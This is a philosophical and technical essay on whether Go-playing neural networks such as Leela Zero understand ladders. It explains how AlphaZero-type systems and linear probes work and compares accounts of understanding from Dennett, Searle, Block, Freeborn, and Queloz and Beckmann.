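# Competence without comprehension in game-playing AI: does a system that reuses a pattern understand it?

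## What the phrase means and how game-playing networks work

Competence without comprehension is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for reliable success at a task by something that does not understand what it is doing. Game-playing programs are convenient for studying it because the best of them beat any human at chess or Go, and researchers can inspect every number they compute when choosing a move. The same pattern can appear in those numbers across thousands of different positions. It is harder to tell whether a program that reuses a pattern this way understands it. The ladder, one of the first tactics a Go beginner learns, is simple enough to make that question precise.

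### The ladder

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last of them takes the whole group off the board. A group with one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it with one move.

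A ladder is a chase in which every attacking move is another atari. The example in *Capturing Stones*, an online chapter for beginners, has white stones on D4 and E4 and black stones on C4, D3, D5 and E3, with Black to play. (Letters mark columns from the left, omitting I, and numbers mark rows from the bottom.) White has two liberties, E5 and F4. If Black takes E5, White extends to F4, has three liberties and escapes. If Black takes F4, White can extend only to E5, which gives two liberties, and Black gives atari again with E6. White then extends to F5, Black plays G5, White extends to F6 and Black plays F7. The stones form a staircase towards the top right corner. Black has to choose the correct side every time. *Capturing Stones* mistakenly gives F5 instead of E6, which would let White extend to E6, gain three liberties and escape. If Black makes no mistakes and the rest of the board is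 empty, Black captures thirty white stones on the 57th and last move of the chase.

If there is also a white stone at Q15, eleven columns and eleven rows away from E4, the position around E4 is the same and the first forty-one moves of the chase can go exactly as before. On the forty-second, White's running group connects to the stone at Q15 and has three liberties again, so Black can no longer give atari. Black is left with a long line of weak stones across the board, which White can attack. The first move of the chase, which would have won thirty stones without the stone at Q15, is now a blunder. Go players call the stone at Q15 a ladder breaker; Pandanet's *Day Eight*, a lesson from an online introduction to the game, uses the term "ladder block". Whether a stone breaks a ladder depends on its exact position. In one Pandanet problem the ladder works despite a white stone near its path,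 but it fails in the next problem, where the stone is one line over.

People get ladders right in different ways. The slow way is reading, which in Go means following the moves out in your head. White has almost no choice of replies, so reading a long ladder takes more patience than imagination. Pandanet gives learners a rule of thumb, which is to keep chasing from the side White has just run to. Someone who applies it faithfully will capture stones without knowing why chasing from the other side fails. Experienced players often just see the answer. In *ladder-reading shortcut* (2011), an online discussion among Go players, one participant asks another how many years of conscious reading went into a glance at a position. He also asks the inventor of a trick for judging ladders how many ladders, out of a collection he has posted, the trick works on. It is useful to ask the same two things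 about a program's quick verdict, where it came from and how far we can trust it.

### Dennett's account

Dennett builds his idea on a comparison between Charles Darwin and Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) quotes a critic named MacKenzie, who objected in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. MacKenzie meant this as a refutation, but Dennett takes it as an accurate summary of a true theory, since natural selection produces eyes and wings without any knowledge of how they work.

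In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett describes how Turing separated calculation from understanding. Computers were once people, clerks who worked out tables for navigation or gunnery and who knew what arithmetic was. Turing broke the clerk's job into smaller steps. If the clerk has trouble telling a row of ten nines from a row of eleven, several smaller steps can replace that act of recognition, each too simple to call for judgement. Once no step needs any understanding, a machine can perform them all and add correctly without knowing what addition is.

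The biological examples in the 2009 article are animals whose behaviour looks calculated. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it does not need to know that this is the reason for doing so. The larva of the caddis fly makes a sieve for harvesting food from water, with much the same design features as a lobster trap. Designers of lobster traps can state the reasons for those features, but nothing in the larva's brain or in natural selection represents them. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. A rule-following beginner at Go is in something like the larva's position, since there is a reason to chase from that side and the beginner does not know it.

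Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, argues that people, too, gain competence before comprehension. Speakers learn to use words before they notice that they are using them, he says, and their understanding of language grows out of the practice. On this view, comprehension is real, comes late and is a matter of degree. The Atlantic essay uses the informal word "sorta" for the lower degrees. A processor sorta understands addition, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when instructed. Many levels further up, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says the same of himself and E=mc². Each level provides slightly cleverer parts for the next, until the combined competences deserve to be called comprehension, and Dennett holds that there is no principled line where this happens.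 According to a review in The New York Review of Books (2017), the central claim of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) is the same idea, that all comprehension arises from uncomprehending competences "compounded over time".

The book also contains a rule, quoted in Clatterbuck's *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), that we should not credit an animal with comprehension where competence alone can explain what it does. Clatterbuck reads Dennett as concluding that genuine comprehension is uniquely human. Dennett takes a slightly softer position in his reply, writing that comprehension is "almost always optional", and partial and variable even in people. He considers it a sensible null hypothesis that an animal lacks human-level comprehension.

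The rule is hard to reconcile with the gradualism. If comprehension is made up of competences, then a sufficiently detailed account of any mind, even a Go master's, will mention only competences, and the rule applied strictly would imply that nobody comprehends anything. The qualification "at the human level" avoids this, but it turns a yes-or-no question about a program into a question of how much and of what kind, and Dennett offers no scale for measuring either. Philosophers who tie understanding to the grasp of an explanation would draw a line where he declines to. His view still supports the default assumption that winning at Go is not, by itself, evidence of comprehension. Anyone who claims that a program comprehends ladders has to point to something that winning alone would not explain.

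On chess, though, Dennett mostly argued with people who were sure that the machine lacked something. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and commentators said that it won by brute force while Kasparov played by insight. In *Higher Games* (2007), written for MIT Technology Review, Dennett replied that saying Kasparov uses insight only means that Kasparov does not know how the good moves come to him. Nobody else knew either, so nobody had evidence that his brain worked by very different means. As far as anyone could tell, it too was a massively parallel search engine, with excellent tricks for ignoring hopeless lines. Dennett added that once Deep Blue's searches had ruled out a type of line it could recognise, it could reuse the result wherever it fitted, "just like Kasparov".

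The argument is good against overconfidence but establishes little more. Nobody could compare the two mechanisms in 2007, but that does not mean they were alike, and Dennett grants that Kasparov's search must have had a very different shape from Deep Blue's. He also mentions a way to tell some chess players apart, which is Bobby Fischer's proposal to shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game. This makes nearly all memorised openings useless, and Dennett thought it far from clear whether people or computers would suffer more, since that depends on who relies more on rote memory. By 2015 he was worried about the opposite mistake. In Edge's *The Singularity* he describes newer systems as grinding out valuable patterns from data with no attempt to make them understand what they are doing, and warns that people habitually credit such systems with too much understanding and then trust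 them where they should not. Neither warning is an account of what happens inside these systems, which depends on how the program is designed.

### Inside an AlphaZero-type system

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without using human games. DeepMind did not release it, but volunteers have built open-source programs with the same basic design. The figures here come from Leela Zero, a Go program that closely follows AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

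Leela Zero's network receives the board as 18 grids of 19 by 19, filled with ones and zeros. Eight grids mark where the stones of the player to move stood over the last eight turns, eight do the same for the opponent, and two record whose turn it is. None of these 6,498 numbers marks a ladder. The first AlphaGo and the current open program KataGo, however, receive the outcome of ladders as an extra input, computed by ordinary code, so a ladder signal inside either of those networks would be unsurprising.

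The numbers then pass through layers. At each crossing of the board, a layer takes the numbers from that crossing and its eight neighbours, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. It replaces negative results with zero. Leela Zero's largest network repeats this through 40 blocks of two layers each, and every block adds its result to what it received, so that information from early blocks can reach the end. After each block the network holds 256 numbers for every crossing, 92,416 in all. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every position, while the weights stay fixed after training.

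In this layout, information travels at most two lines per block, so a stone eleven lines away cannot affect the activations at the foot of a ladder until after five or six blocks. The network also applies the same weights at every crossing, so a combination of weights that responds to a shape in one corner will also respond to it in the middle of the board. The architecture therefore accounts for part of any reuse across the board. It does not do the same for rotations. A ladder running to the top right and one running to the bottom left are different inputs, and the network has to learn both.

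The network computes two outputs from its last activations. The policy output is a probability for each possible next move, of which Go has 362, counting the pass. The value output is one number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move.

A separate program then uses both outputs to search, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the current position and tries out a line of moves in memory. At each step it picks the move a with the highest score

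Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far after that move, P(a) is the policy probability, N(a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When the line reaches a position that the search has not seen before, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the line. Say c is 1 and N is 100. A favourite with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, tried 80 times, scores about 0.16. A neglected move with P = 0.1 and Q = 0, tried 4 times, scores 0.20, so the neglected move gets the next look. After a set number of rounds, up to 1,600 in Leela Zero's training, the program normally plays the move it has tried most.

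Training joins the two parts. The program plays game after game against itself with search switched on. Afterwards an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, position by position, so as to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the value the network gave. The first term is therefore the error in predicting the winner. In the second term π(a) is the share of its tries that the search spent on move a, and p(a) is the policy probability, so the term is large when the network gave little probability to moves that the search came to favour. The policy learns to produce at once what the search needed hundreds of tries to find. A better policy makes for better search, which in turn gives the policy a better target. Nobody tells the network about ladders at any point. Whatever it computes about them,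 it computes because doing so helped to predict winners and searched moves, and AlphaGo Zero managed ladders only late in its training, after many ideas that people find harder.

"The system" can therefore mean the network alone or the network together with its search. Suppose the network gives a high probability to starting a ladder that a distant stone breaks, but the search plays the ladder out, finds the breaker and rejects the move. The network has then misjudged the ladder, although the combination has judged it correctly. Claims about strength usually concern the combination. For example, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, call AlphaZero superhuman when its network works with the search. The internal representations they study, however, belong to the network alone, and the strength of the combination does not by itself show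 that the network understands the game.

Dennett would not grant that the search must be the comprehending part just because it looks ahead, as a person does when reading out moves in a game. He calls creatures "Popperian", after the philosopher Karl Popper, if they try out actions in an internal model before risking them in the world, and he holds that they need not comprehend their models. Clatterbuck asks what, in that case, chooses among the imagined outcomes. Dennett replies that in simple creatures an immediate feeling ranks the options; some of them just smell bad. In an AlphaZero-type program, the value output ranks the imagined positions by giving each a number, and the search can use that number without a reason for it.

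### Directions, subspaces and reading them out

An imaginary network with only three activations can illustrate what it means for a network to reuse a pattern. Its activations can be written as a list, or vector, such as (4, 7, 2). A direction is one weighted combination of the activations. With the weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the vector (4, 7, 2) gives 0.6 × 4 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. A linear read-out uses such a sum to get a fact about the position from the activations. The table applies two linear read-outs to five invented positions, the first with the weights above and the second with the weights (0, 1, 0).

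| Position | Activations | Read-out with (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Read-out with (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ladder, works | (4, 7, 2) | 4.0 | 7 |
| Short ladder, works | (0, 1, 5) | 4.0 | 1 |
| Long ladder, broken | (2, 7, 1) | 2.0 | 7 |
| Short ladder, broken | (1, 1, 2) | 2.2 | 1 |
| No ladder | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

No single activation separates the working ladders from the broken ones. The third, for instance, is 2 in both a working ladder and a broken one. The first read-out does separate them, with any value above 3 meaning that the ladder works. The information is spread over two of the network's activations, so someone who inspected them one at a time would miss it.

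The second read-out tracks how long the ladder is. Together the two directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0). In three dimensions, this subspace is a flat plane through the origin. Every activation vector has a part that lies in the plane, given here by the two read-outs, and a part at right angles to it, which may encode information unrelated to ladders. The subspace is active in a position when the part lying in it is larger than in positions without a ladder by a clear margin, which the researcher sets.

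In a real network the vector for one crossing has 256 entries, and nobody knows the weights beforehand. Researchers collect positions, label each one by whether the ladder works, and fit the weights that best predict the label from the activations. A small model fitted this way is called a probe. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to look for chess ideas in AlphaZero, from the passed pawn to the evaluation of a whole position. They kept the probes simple because a powerful enough probe could compute whether a ladder works from any faithful copy of the board, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so it can do less on its own. The network's next layer also starts by computing weighted sums, so the rest of the network could easily use whatever a linear probe finds. Researchers have tested whether Leela Zero does use such information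 about ladders by altering its activations and observing the effect on its policy.

Reuse means that one direction or subspace carries the same information in many different positions. For ladders, the most favourable finding would be a subspace of activations in one layer of the network that is active whenever there is a ladder and inactive whenever there is none. This would hold across thousands of positions, with ladders short and long, working and broken, in every part of the board and amid different kinds of fighting. The program would also play ladders well, with or without search. Would such a system understand ladders?

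## What it would take to understand a pattern

Two people can agree on everything such a program does, and on everything that happens inside it, and still disagree about whether it understands ladders. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws and ignores air resistance. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. Two scientists who accept these scores can still disagree about which program understands more. One who thinks that understanding consists in good performance will rank LOOK-UP higher. Another, who takes performance only as indirect evidence of understanding, will look at how the programs work and rank EQUATION higher, because it contains the relation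 between time and distance that the table leaves implicit.

Chen and colleagues also ask anyone who makes a claim about understanding to say which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand. For ladders, the system could be the network alone or the network with its search. The claim could be that it understands whether a particular ladder works, or why ladders work at all. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several standards for understanding, and a network that plays ladders well meets some of them far more easily than others.

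### Mastery

The simplest standard is that understanding ladders means being good at them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, attribute this view to two philosophers and argue against both. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is practical mastery. He says that students who want to understand mathematics should practise the moves until they can make the right inferences, rather than wait for an inner light to come on. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, in both people and AI.

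We usually judge whether people understand something by testing whether they can use it. A Go teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands ladders sets some problems. If the pupil solves them all, including the ones where a stone stands just beside the ladder's path, the teacher moves on. It would be strange for the teacher to insist that the pupil might still not understand.

Queloz and Beckmann object that competence concerns what someone manages to do, while understanding concerns how their mind is organised. Two students can get the same perfect mark even if one has memorised the answers, and their understanding differs even before another exam reveals it. People can also be competent for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Achilles, for example, was reliably good in battle mostly because he was strong and fast.

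A defender of mastery can reply that the student who learned the answers by heart only looked competent, and that enough new questions would expose him. If no possible question could tell the two students apart, it is hard to say what difference is left. This is a good reply in principle, but nobody can ask all the questions. Someone judging a Go program sees it handle a few thousand ladders and has to guess about the rest.

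If mastery means being right about ladders, the standard also has the odd consequence that ordinary code can meet it. KataGo's ladder routine follows the chase move by move and reports how it ends, so it would understand ladders better than most people do. Brandom's version can avoid this because it is about inferences, and a player who has mastered ladders knows what follows from them. For example, if the ladder works, Black can make a cut that would otherwise fail. White, who is losing the chase, may still gain by playing a stone in its path that also threatens something else, since Black cannot answer both threats. The routine computes none of this. To meet this fuller standard, a network would have to judge ladders correctly in unfamiliar positions and also play the rest of the game accordingly.

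### Explanation

Many philosophers would say that beginners who chase by rule of thumb lack understanding because they don't grasp why the rule works. Stephen Grimm describes understanding as seeing how the parts of something relate to each other, and Jonathan Kvanvig as grasping the conceptual and explanatory connections between pieces of information. Alison Hills links it to handling new and counterfactual cases and to giving explanations. Queloz and Beckmann, who bring these accounts together, compare a new driver with a mechanic. The driver knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic knows that a faulty thermostat can stop the coolant from circulating, and can therefore work out which repair will help.

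For a ladder, the explanation is that White escapes only by reaching three liberties, which requires a white stone on the path. Someone who grasps this can work out what would happen if that stone were black, or stood one line over, without having seen either position before. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward for the view that "seeing" or "grasping" connections is just this ability to say what would happen if things were different.

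Many experts would fail a standard that required them to give reasons. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that a physicist catches a ball without solving equations, and that chess grandmasters rely on recognising structures they cannot fully put into words. On a strict reading of the standard, an amateur who can explain ladders might understand them while a professional who judges them at a glance does not.

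Queloz and Beckmann answer this sensibly by treating explanation as a way for people to pass their understanding on to others. The ability to explain is then good evidence of understanding, but a grandmaster can understand a pattern without being able to explain it. The remaining requirement is the ability to handle counterfactual cases, which is all one could ask of a network with no language.

For a Go network, though, most counterfactual questions are more positions to evaluate. To ask what would happen without the stone at Q15, one removes the stone and runs the network again. A correct answer shows that the network can handle that position, which the mastery standard already required. The explanatory standard requires more only when the question changes something that stayed the same throughout training. Suppose that diagonal neighbours also counted as liberties. A player who knows why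 ladders work can say that the ladder would fail, because the fleeing stones would always have too many liberties. Leela Zero's input cannot specify a capture rule, so nobody can ask it this question. One can count this as a failing of the network, or conclude that the standard does not suit systems of this kind. Either way, good ladder play under the usual rules does not meet the explanatory standard.

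### Compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proposed that "comprehension is compression". The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld developed this idea in more detail. According to Queloz and Beckmann's summary, he holds that a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation of it that she can use to produce useful information about it from a shorter description. The classic case is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. With these laws and a few observations of Venus, one can calculate its later positions instead of storing them.

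Information theory makes this precise. A model M compresses some data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L is length in bits. L(M) is the cost of writing down the model, and L(D|M) is the cost of writing down whatever the model fails to predict. Take a million ladder positions, half of them with working ladders. A plain list of the verdicts needs one bit for each position, so a million bits. Now suppose that a rule takes 2,000 bits to write down and is wrong about one position in a hundred. Recording where it goes wrong takes about 81,000 bits. The rule and its exceptions together need 83,000 bits, about a twelfth of the list.

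This explains what is wrong with learning by rote. Someone who memorises verdicts has to store a separate one for every position, whereas the rule stays the same length however many positions it covers. The same idea explains why understanding helps with prediction, since a model does not have to store what it can predict.

But compression doesn't always require understanding. Queloz and Beckmann imagine an ingenious stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, making the book much shorter without teaching anyone anything about the planets. A .zip program also shortens a text without understanding what it is about. They reply that compression always exploits some structure, but not necessarily the structure of the thing described. A .zip program exploits repeated strings and frequent symbols, which are real patterns in the text, and the stenographer exploits patterns in Brahe's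 notation. Only Kepler's version can be used to predict where Venus will be next week, because he found patterns in the motion of the planets.

A program for storing Go game records could use the staircase shape of ladders to save space, because once a chase is under way the next move is easy to guess. It would compress every long ladder but contain no information about whether the stone at Q15 rescues White.

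If this reply is right, comprehension takes more than compression, because it also depends on what the compression captures. Queloz and Beckmann accept this and call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. Freeborn similarly considers compression necessary for understanding but not sufficient. The smallest set of basic ideas is also not always the easiest to think with. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives from a single one, the Sheffer stroke, where A↑B means "not both A and B". This leaves one symbol to learn, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and everyday reasoning becomes much harder to follow.

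The formula is also hard to apply to a real network. Leela Zero's largest network has 80 layers with about 590,000 weights each, or some 47 million in all. Even at one bit per weight, that is far longer than the list of a million verdicts. But the same weights also handle everything else in Go, and nobody knows what share of them are used for ladders. The answer also depends on the size of the list, since any network of fixed size that judged ladders well would be shorter than a long enough list of verdicts. Freeborn suggests a more practical sign, that a lookup strategy grows with the number of examples while a real regularity does not. For ladders, one would check whether the network uses the same machinery for new lengths, directions and surroundings or needs separate machinery for each.

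### An internal model

Kepler's laws differ from shorthand because they correspond to how the planets move, and Freeborn makes this kind of correspondence the standard. On his account, a system understands some property of a target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without having memorised the cases.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target.
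- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For Leela Zero, the target is Go and the property is whether a ladder works. The model would be some of the network's activations and the weights that produce them. The links are the fixed conventions that turn a board into 18 grids of numbers and the policy output into moves.

Freeborn's test for memorisation is that the verdict should survive changes that make no difference:

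p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

Here ω is a position, π(ω) is the same position after an irrelevant change, and p̂ is the verdict of the system S. For a ladder, an irrelevant change might be a few extra stones in a corner far from the path. Freeborn says that what counts as irrelevant depends on one's interests, but in Go one can check by reading the ladder out again after the change. The verdict also has to change when a stone lands on the path, because a network that called every ladder good would pass a test of stability alone.

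Training a probe to read the correct verdict from the network's activations is not enough to meet the last condition. It shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, and a probe added afterwards is not part of the system.

Queloz and Beckmann explain why an internal model matters even when the play is good by asking what the concept of understanding is for. People have to decide whom to trust and learn from, so they want to know who will still succeed when conditions change, an ability Queloz and Beckmann call robust competence. It is hard to observe directly because establishing it takes a long track record, and most of that record comes from routine cases, where fragile competence looks the same. People therefore look for a mental model of how the parts of the subject relate, since such a model usually produces robust competence. They can check for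 one much faster, by asking for the principle behind an answer or posing a hard case. On this argument, the concept of understanding is a proxy for robust competence, and it is useful because looking for a model lets people predict success in new cases better than they could from past results alone.

I think this is the best available reason for looking inside a Go network instead of only counting its wins. But the usual signs of understanding are useful only if they correlate with it, and our evidence that they do comes from experience with people. Queloz and Beckmann say these signs, which include accurate prediction, concise explanation and errors that follow a pattern, work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them all without a model. The signs tend to occur together in people but may not in machines, and a Go network already makes predictions without explaining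 them.

Their explanation is that people need to show their understanding to others and teach it, so human understanding tends towards a few principles that can be stated. A system trained only for accuracy doesn't have to do either, so it is likely to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. AlphaZero-type training includes a small penalty on large weights, which slightly favours simpler solutions, but it doesn't reward a network for being easy to explain.

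A more serious difficulty is that the standard depends on what counts as part of the system. In one of Freeborn's experiments, a small network learned a formula that is zero exactly on the surface of a torus, the shape of a doughnut. It trained on 262,144 separate points, and the training data included no explicit information about holes. Freeborn used a separate program to extract the surface from the network's outputs so that its holes could be counted. The surface had exactly one, and he concludes that the network has a form of understanding of this property. His main text includes the program in the system, but a footnote describes it as a tool of the human investigator. If it is only a tool, the network never derives the number of holes and so does not meet his last condition.

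Freeborn's experiment with the orbit of Mars raises a similar question about credit. He trained two networks on Brahe's observations. One fitted the planet's position in the sky directly to the date, and reproduced the observations without containing any orbit. The other had to describe the motion as an ellipse around the Sun. It found a period of 687 days and an eccentricity of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. This looks much more like what Kepler achieved, but Freeborn had supplied the ellipse and the network only had to find the numbers. He accepts that its understanding depends on these assumptions. KataGo's network is in a comparable position because it is given its ladder results ready-made.

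Freeborn answers the boundary problem by requiring that the links between model and target be fixed in advance, run automatically and belong to the system's normal operation. This seems right, and it gives fairly clear results for Go. Leela Zero's search counts as part of the system when the claim is about the whole program, but a researcher's probe never does.

An internal model can also be more or less developed. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three tiers in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They wrote about language models, but the tiers also apply to Go with little adjustment.

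**Conceptual understanding** means that one direction in the activations represents the same thing in all its different forms. The main example is a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. A direction for ladders would similarly have to respond to ladders of all kinds, respond strongly to nothing else, and affect the choice of move.

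**State-of-the-world understanding** means that the system represents how things currently stand and, in its more demanding form, keeps that representation up to date. For ladders, the system would represent whether the ladder on the board works, which changes when a breaker appears. Representing where the stones are is easy for Leela Zero, since its input already contains their positions.

**Principled understanding** means that a compact mechanism replaces a collection of separate facts. In a Go network, this would be a single procedure that uses liberties and the stones along a ladder's path to determine whether the ladder works, whatever its length or direction.

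Freeborn doubts that networks usually get this far. Under his fractured understanding hypothesis, deep networks often understand something real, but in pieces. A network might have one mechanism for ladders that run to the top right and another for those that run to the bottom left, or it might handle short ladders well but only guess roughly at long ones. Each piece would track a real regularity, but together they would not form a general account of ladders. The network's internal variables may also differ from those people use, such as liberties. He thinks this happens because training finds patchworks more easily, and there is little pressure to replace one that predicts well enough. Training can produce something more unified if it favours simplicity strongly enough and the task has a simple rule, as he reports for a small network that learned a form of addition.

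The hypothesis fits the uneven performance of many AI systems, but it is easy to apply too loosely. If every success counts as understanding and every failure as a fracture, no result could count against it. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which changes a network should cope with if it has a given piece of understanding. Freeborn also admits that much human understanding is probably piecemeal, so being piecemeal does not by itself distinguish a network's understanding from a person's.

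### Meaning, stakes and experience

Some people would say all of this is beside the point, because they think a computer program cannot understand anything merely by running. The best-known argument for this view is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a book of instructions to work out which Chinese characters to send back. The replies are good enough that people outside believe the person understands Chinese. Searle says that the person understands none of it, and that a computer is in the same situation because it too only follows rules for handling symbols.

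The argument is easy to adapt to Go. The person in the room would be given Leela Zero's 18 grids of ones and zeros, the network's weights, and instructions for multiplying and adding. After doing the arithmetic, he would read off the move with the highest number. He would be playing strong Go without knowing that it was a game.

A common response, which Freeborn describes in the terms of his own account, is that the system made up of the person and the book may understand Chinese even if the person does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and would still not understand a word. In the Go version, evaluating one position takes about 17 billion multiplications, which would take him about 540 years at one a second. This does not refute Searle, but it makes the person's ignorance seem like weak evidence about the system, since he does so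 little of the system's work at any moment.

Chinese also differs from Go because the Chinese word for rain refers to something outside the room, and nothing in the instructions connects the character with wet streets. A ladder, by contrast, is a set of relations between stones on a grid, and the input contains all of them, so much less is missing. One can still object that the numbers mean nothing to the network. Beckmann and Queloz describe a reply by Mollo and Millière, who argue that training selects internal states for what they do and thereby gives them functions. A direction with the function of representing ladders would be in error if it became active where there was no ladder, even if nobody noticed. Not everyone will accept that having a function is enough for meaning.

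Similar doubts lie behind the claim that chess programs do not know chess, and behind the stronger claim that AI cannot play games at all. On this view, playing a game means accepting its rules and trying to win within them because one cares about the result, at least for the moment. A person can lose interest or let a child win. If Leela Zero's programmers had reversed the sign of the game results in training, it would have worked just as steadily towards losing. I find it plausible that such a program is not playing in the full sense. But understanding ladders does not seem to depend on its attitude to the game, since a retired professional who no longer cares who wins still understands them.

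The remaining candidate is conscious experience. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers used to dismiss the idea that understanding requires it, but that some now take it more seriously because imagining seems to add something. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth may still feel they understand this better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. A Go player who pictures the staircase running into the stone at Q15 may gain something similar. But without a widely accepted theory of consciousness, nobody can tell from a network's activations whether it has any experience. Requiring experience also doesn't help distinguish a network that reads ladders properly from one that guesses.

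### Choosing between the standards

Which standard to use depends on why one is asking. Someone who only needs to know whether a program will handle ladders in future games can start with mastery, but will soon want evidence about its internal model, because past games cover so few of the possible positions. Someone who hopes to learn from the program also needs explanations. Neither needs to settle whether the program has experiences, but someone who wants to know what kind of thing it is might. I think the internal-model standard is the most useful for most claims about game-playing networks, because researchers can test it and it can distinguish two programs with the same record.

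| Standard | Evidence for understanding ladders | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Correct play in unfamiliar ladders of every length and direction, and moves elsewhere that take the result into account | Failures as soon as positions stop resembling familiar ones |
| Explanation | Correct answers when the rules change, or correct reasons from a system that can give them | Correct verdicts under the usual rules only, or reasons that do not match the play |
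| Compression | The same machinery handles new kinds of ladder, and exploits how liberties work | Separate machinery for each kind of ladder, or savings that depend only on how game records look |
| Internal model | Activations that follow whether the ladder works, ignore irrelevant stones and influence the move | A verdict that a probe can read but the network does not use, or errors without any pattern |
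| Meaning, stakes or experience | Internal states whose function is to represent ladders (for meaning), or signs of caring or consciousness (for the stricter versions) | For Searle, the mere fact that the system works by following formal rules |

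## Whether reusing a pattern shows understanding

An internal model of ladders has to work for ladders the network has never met, so it is natural to take reuse as a sign of one. If the same subspace is active in thousands of different ladders, the network seems to have found what they share. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A system that stored a separate answer for every position would not understand ladders, however well it played them.
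2. This network does not do that. It handles many ladders through one internal pattern.
3. A system that handles many cases through one pattern has grasped what the cases have in common.
4. Therefore this network has grasped what ladders have in common.

The claim about stored answers is well supported. Reuse alone does not provide enough evidence that the network has a single pattern, or that having one amounts to grasping what ladders share.

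### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can keep up an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a string that begins with it and types that string's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a string that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything.

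A lookup table for Go would list every position with a good move beside it. Chess programs use tables like this for endings with few pieces. The Go table would get every ladder right, with or without a stone at Q15. Its moves would be as good in every position as those of a perfect player who reads out every ladder, but the two would arrive at their moves in obviously different ways. This is a problem for anyone who equates understanding with mastery.

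Block thinks his machine is unintelligent because it does only the most elementary processing. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly on both boards, but his play is no evidence of his intelligence. The machine's cleverness also comes from someone else, but Block adds in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident. So a table that a program had filled by playing against itself would not make a machine intelligent just because the moves weren't borrowed.

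A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine has no intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. That explanation is harder to defend for the Go table, because all it does is play good moves.

Block thinks that Martians who behaved like us would still be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. His example rules out intelligence only in machines that produce their behaviour with very little processing and an enormous memory. He says that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and that he wishes he could say more about what this is. His example therefore supports the claim that a table does not understand ladders, but it doesn't show what a system would need in order to understand them.

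### How much a network could store

Go has far too many positions for a real network to work like Block's machine. Each of the 361 crossings is empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Only about one in a hundred is legal, which leaves some 10¹⁷⁰ positions. At 32 bits each, Leela Zero's 47 million weights take up 1.5 billion bits. Recording one position takes 572 bits. If the network used all its weights for storage, it could hold about 2.6 million positions with a yes-or-no verdict on each, as many as occur in 13,000 games of 200 moves.

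Block faced a similar objection, that his machine could not be built because an hour's conversation allows roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But the argument from reuse is about an actual network, so the numbers matter here, and they show that the network is not a complete table.

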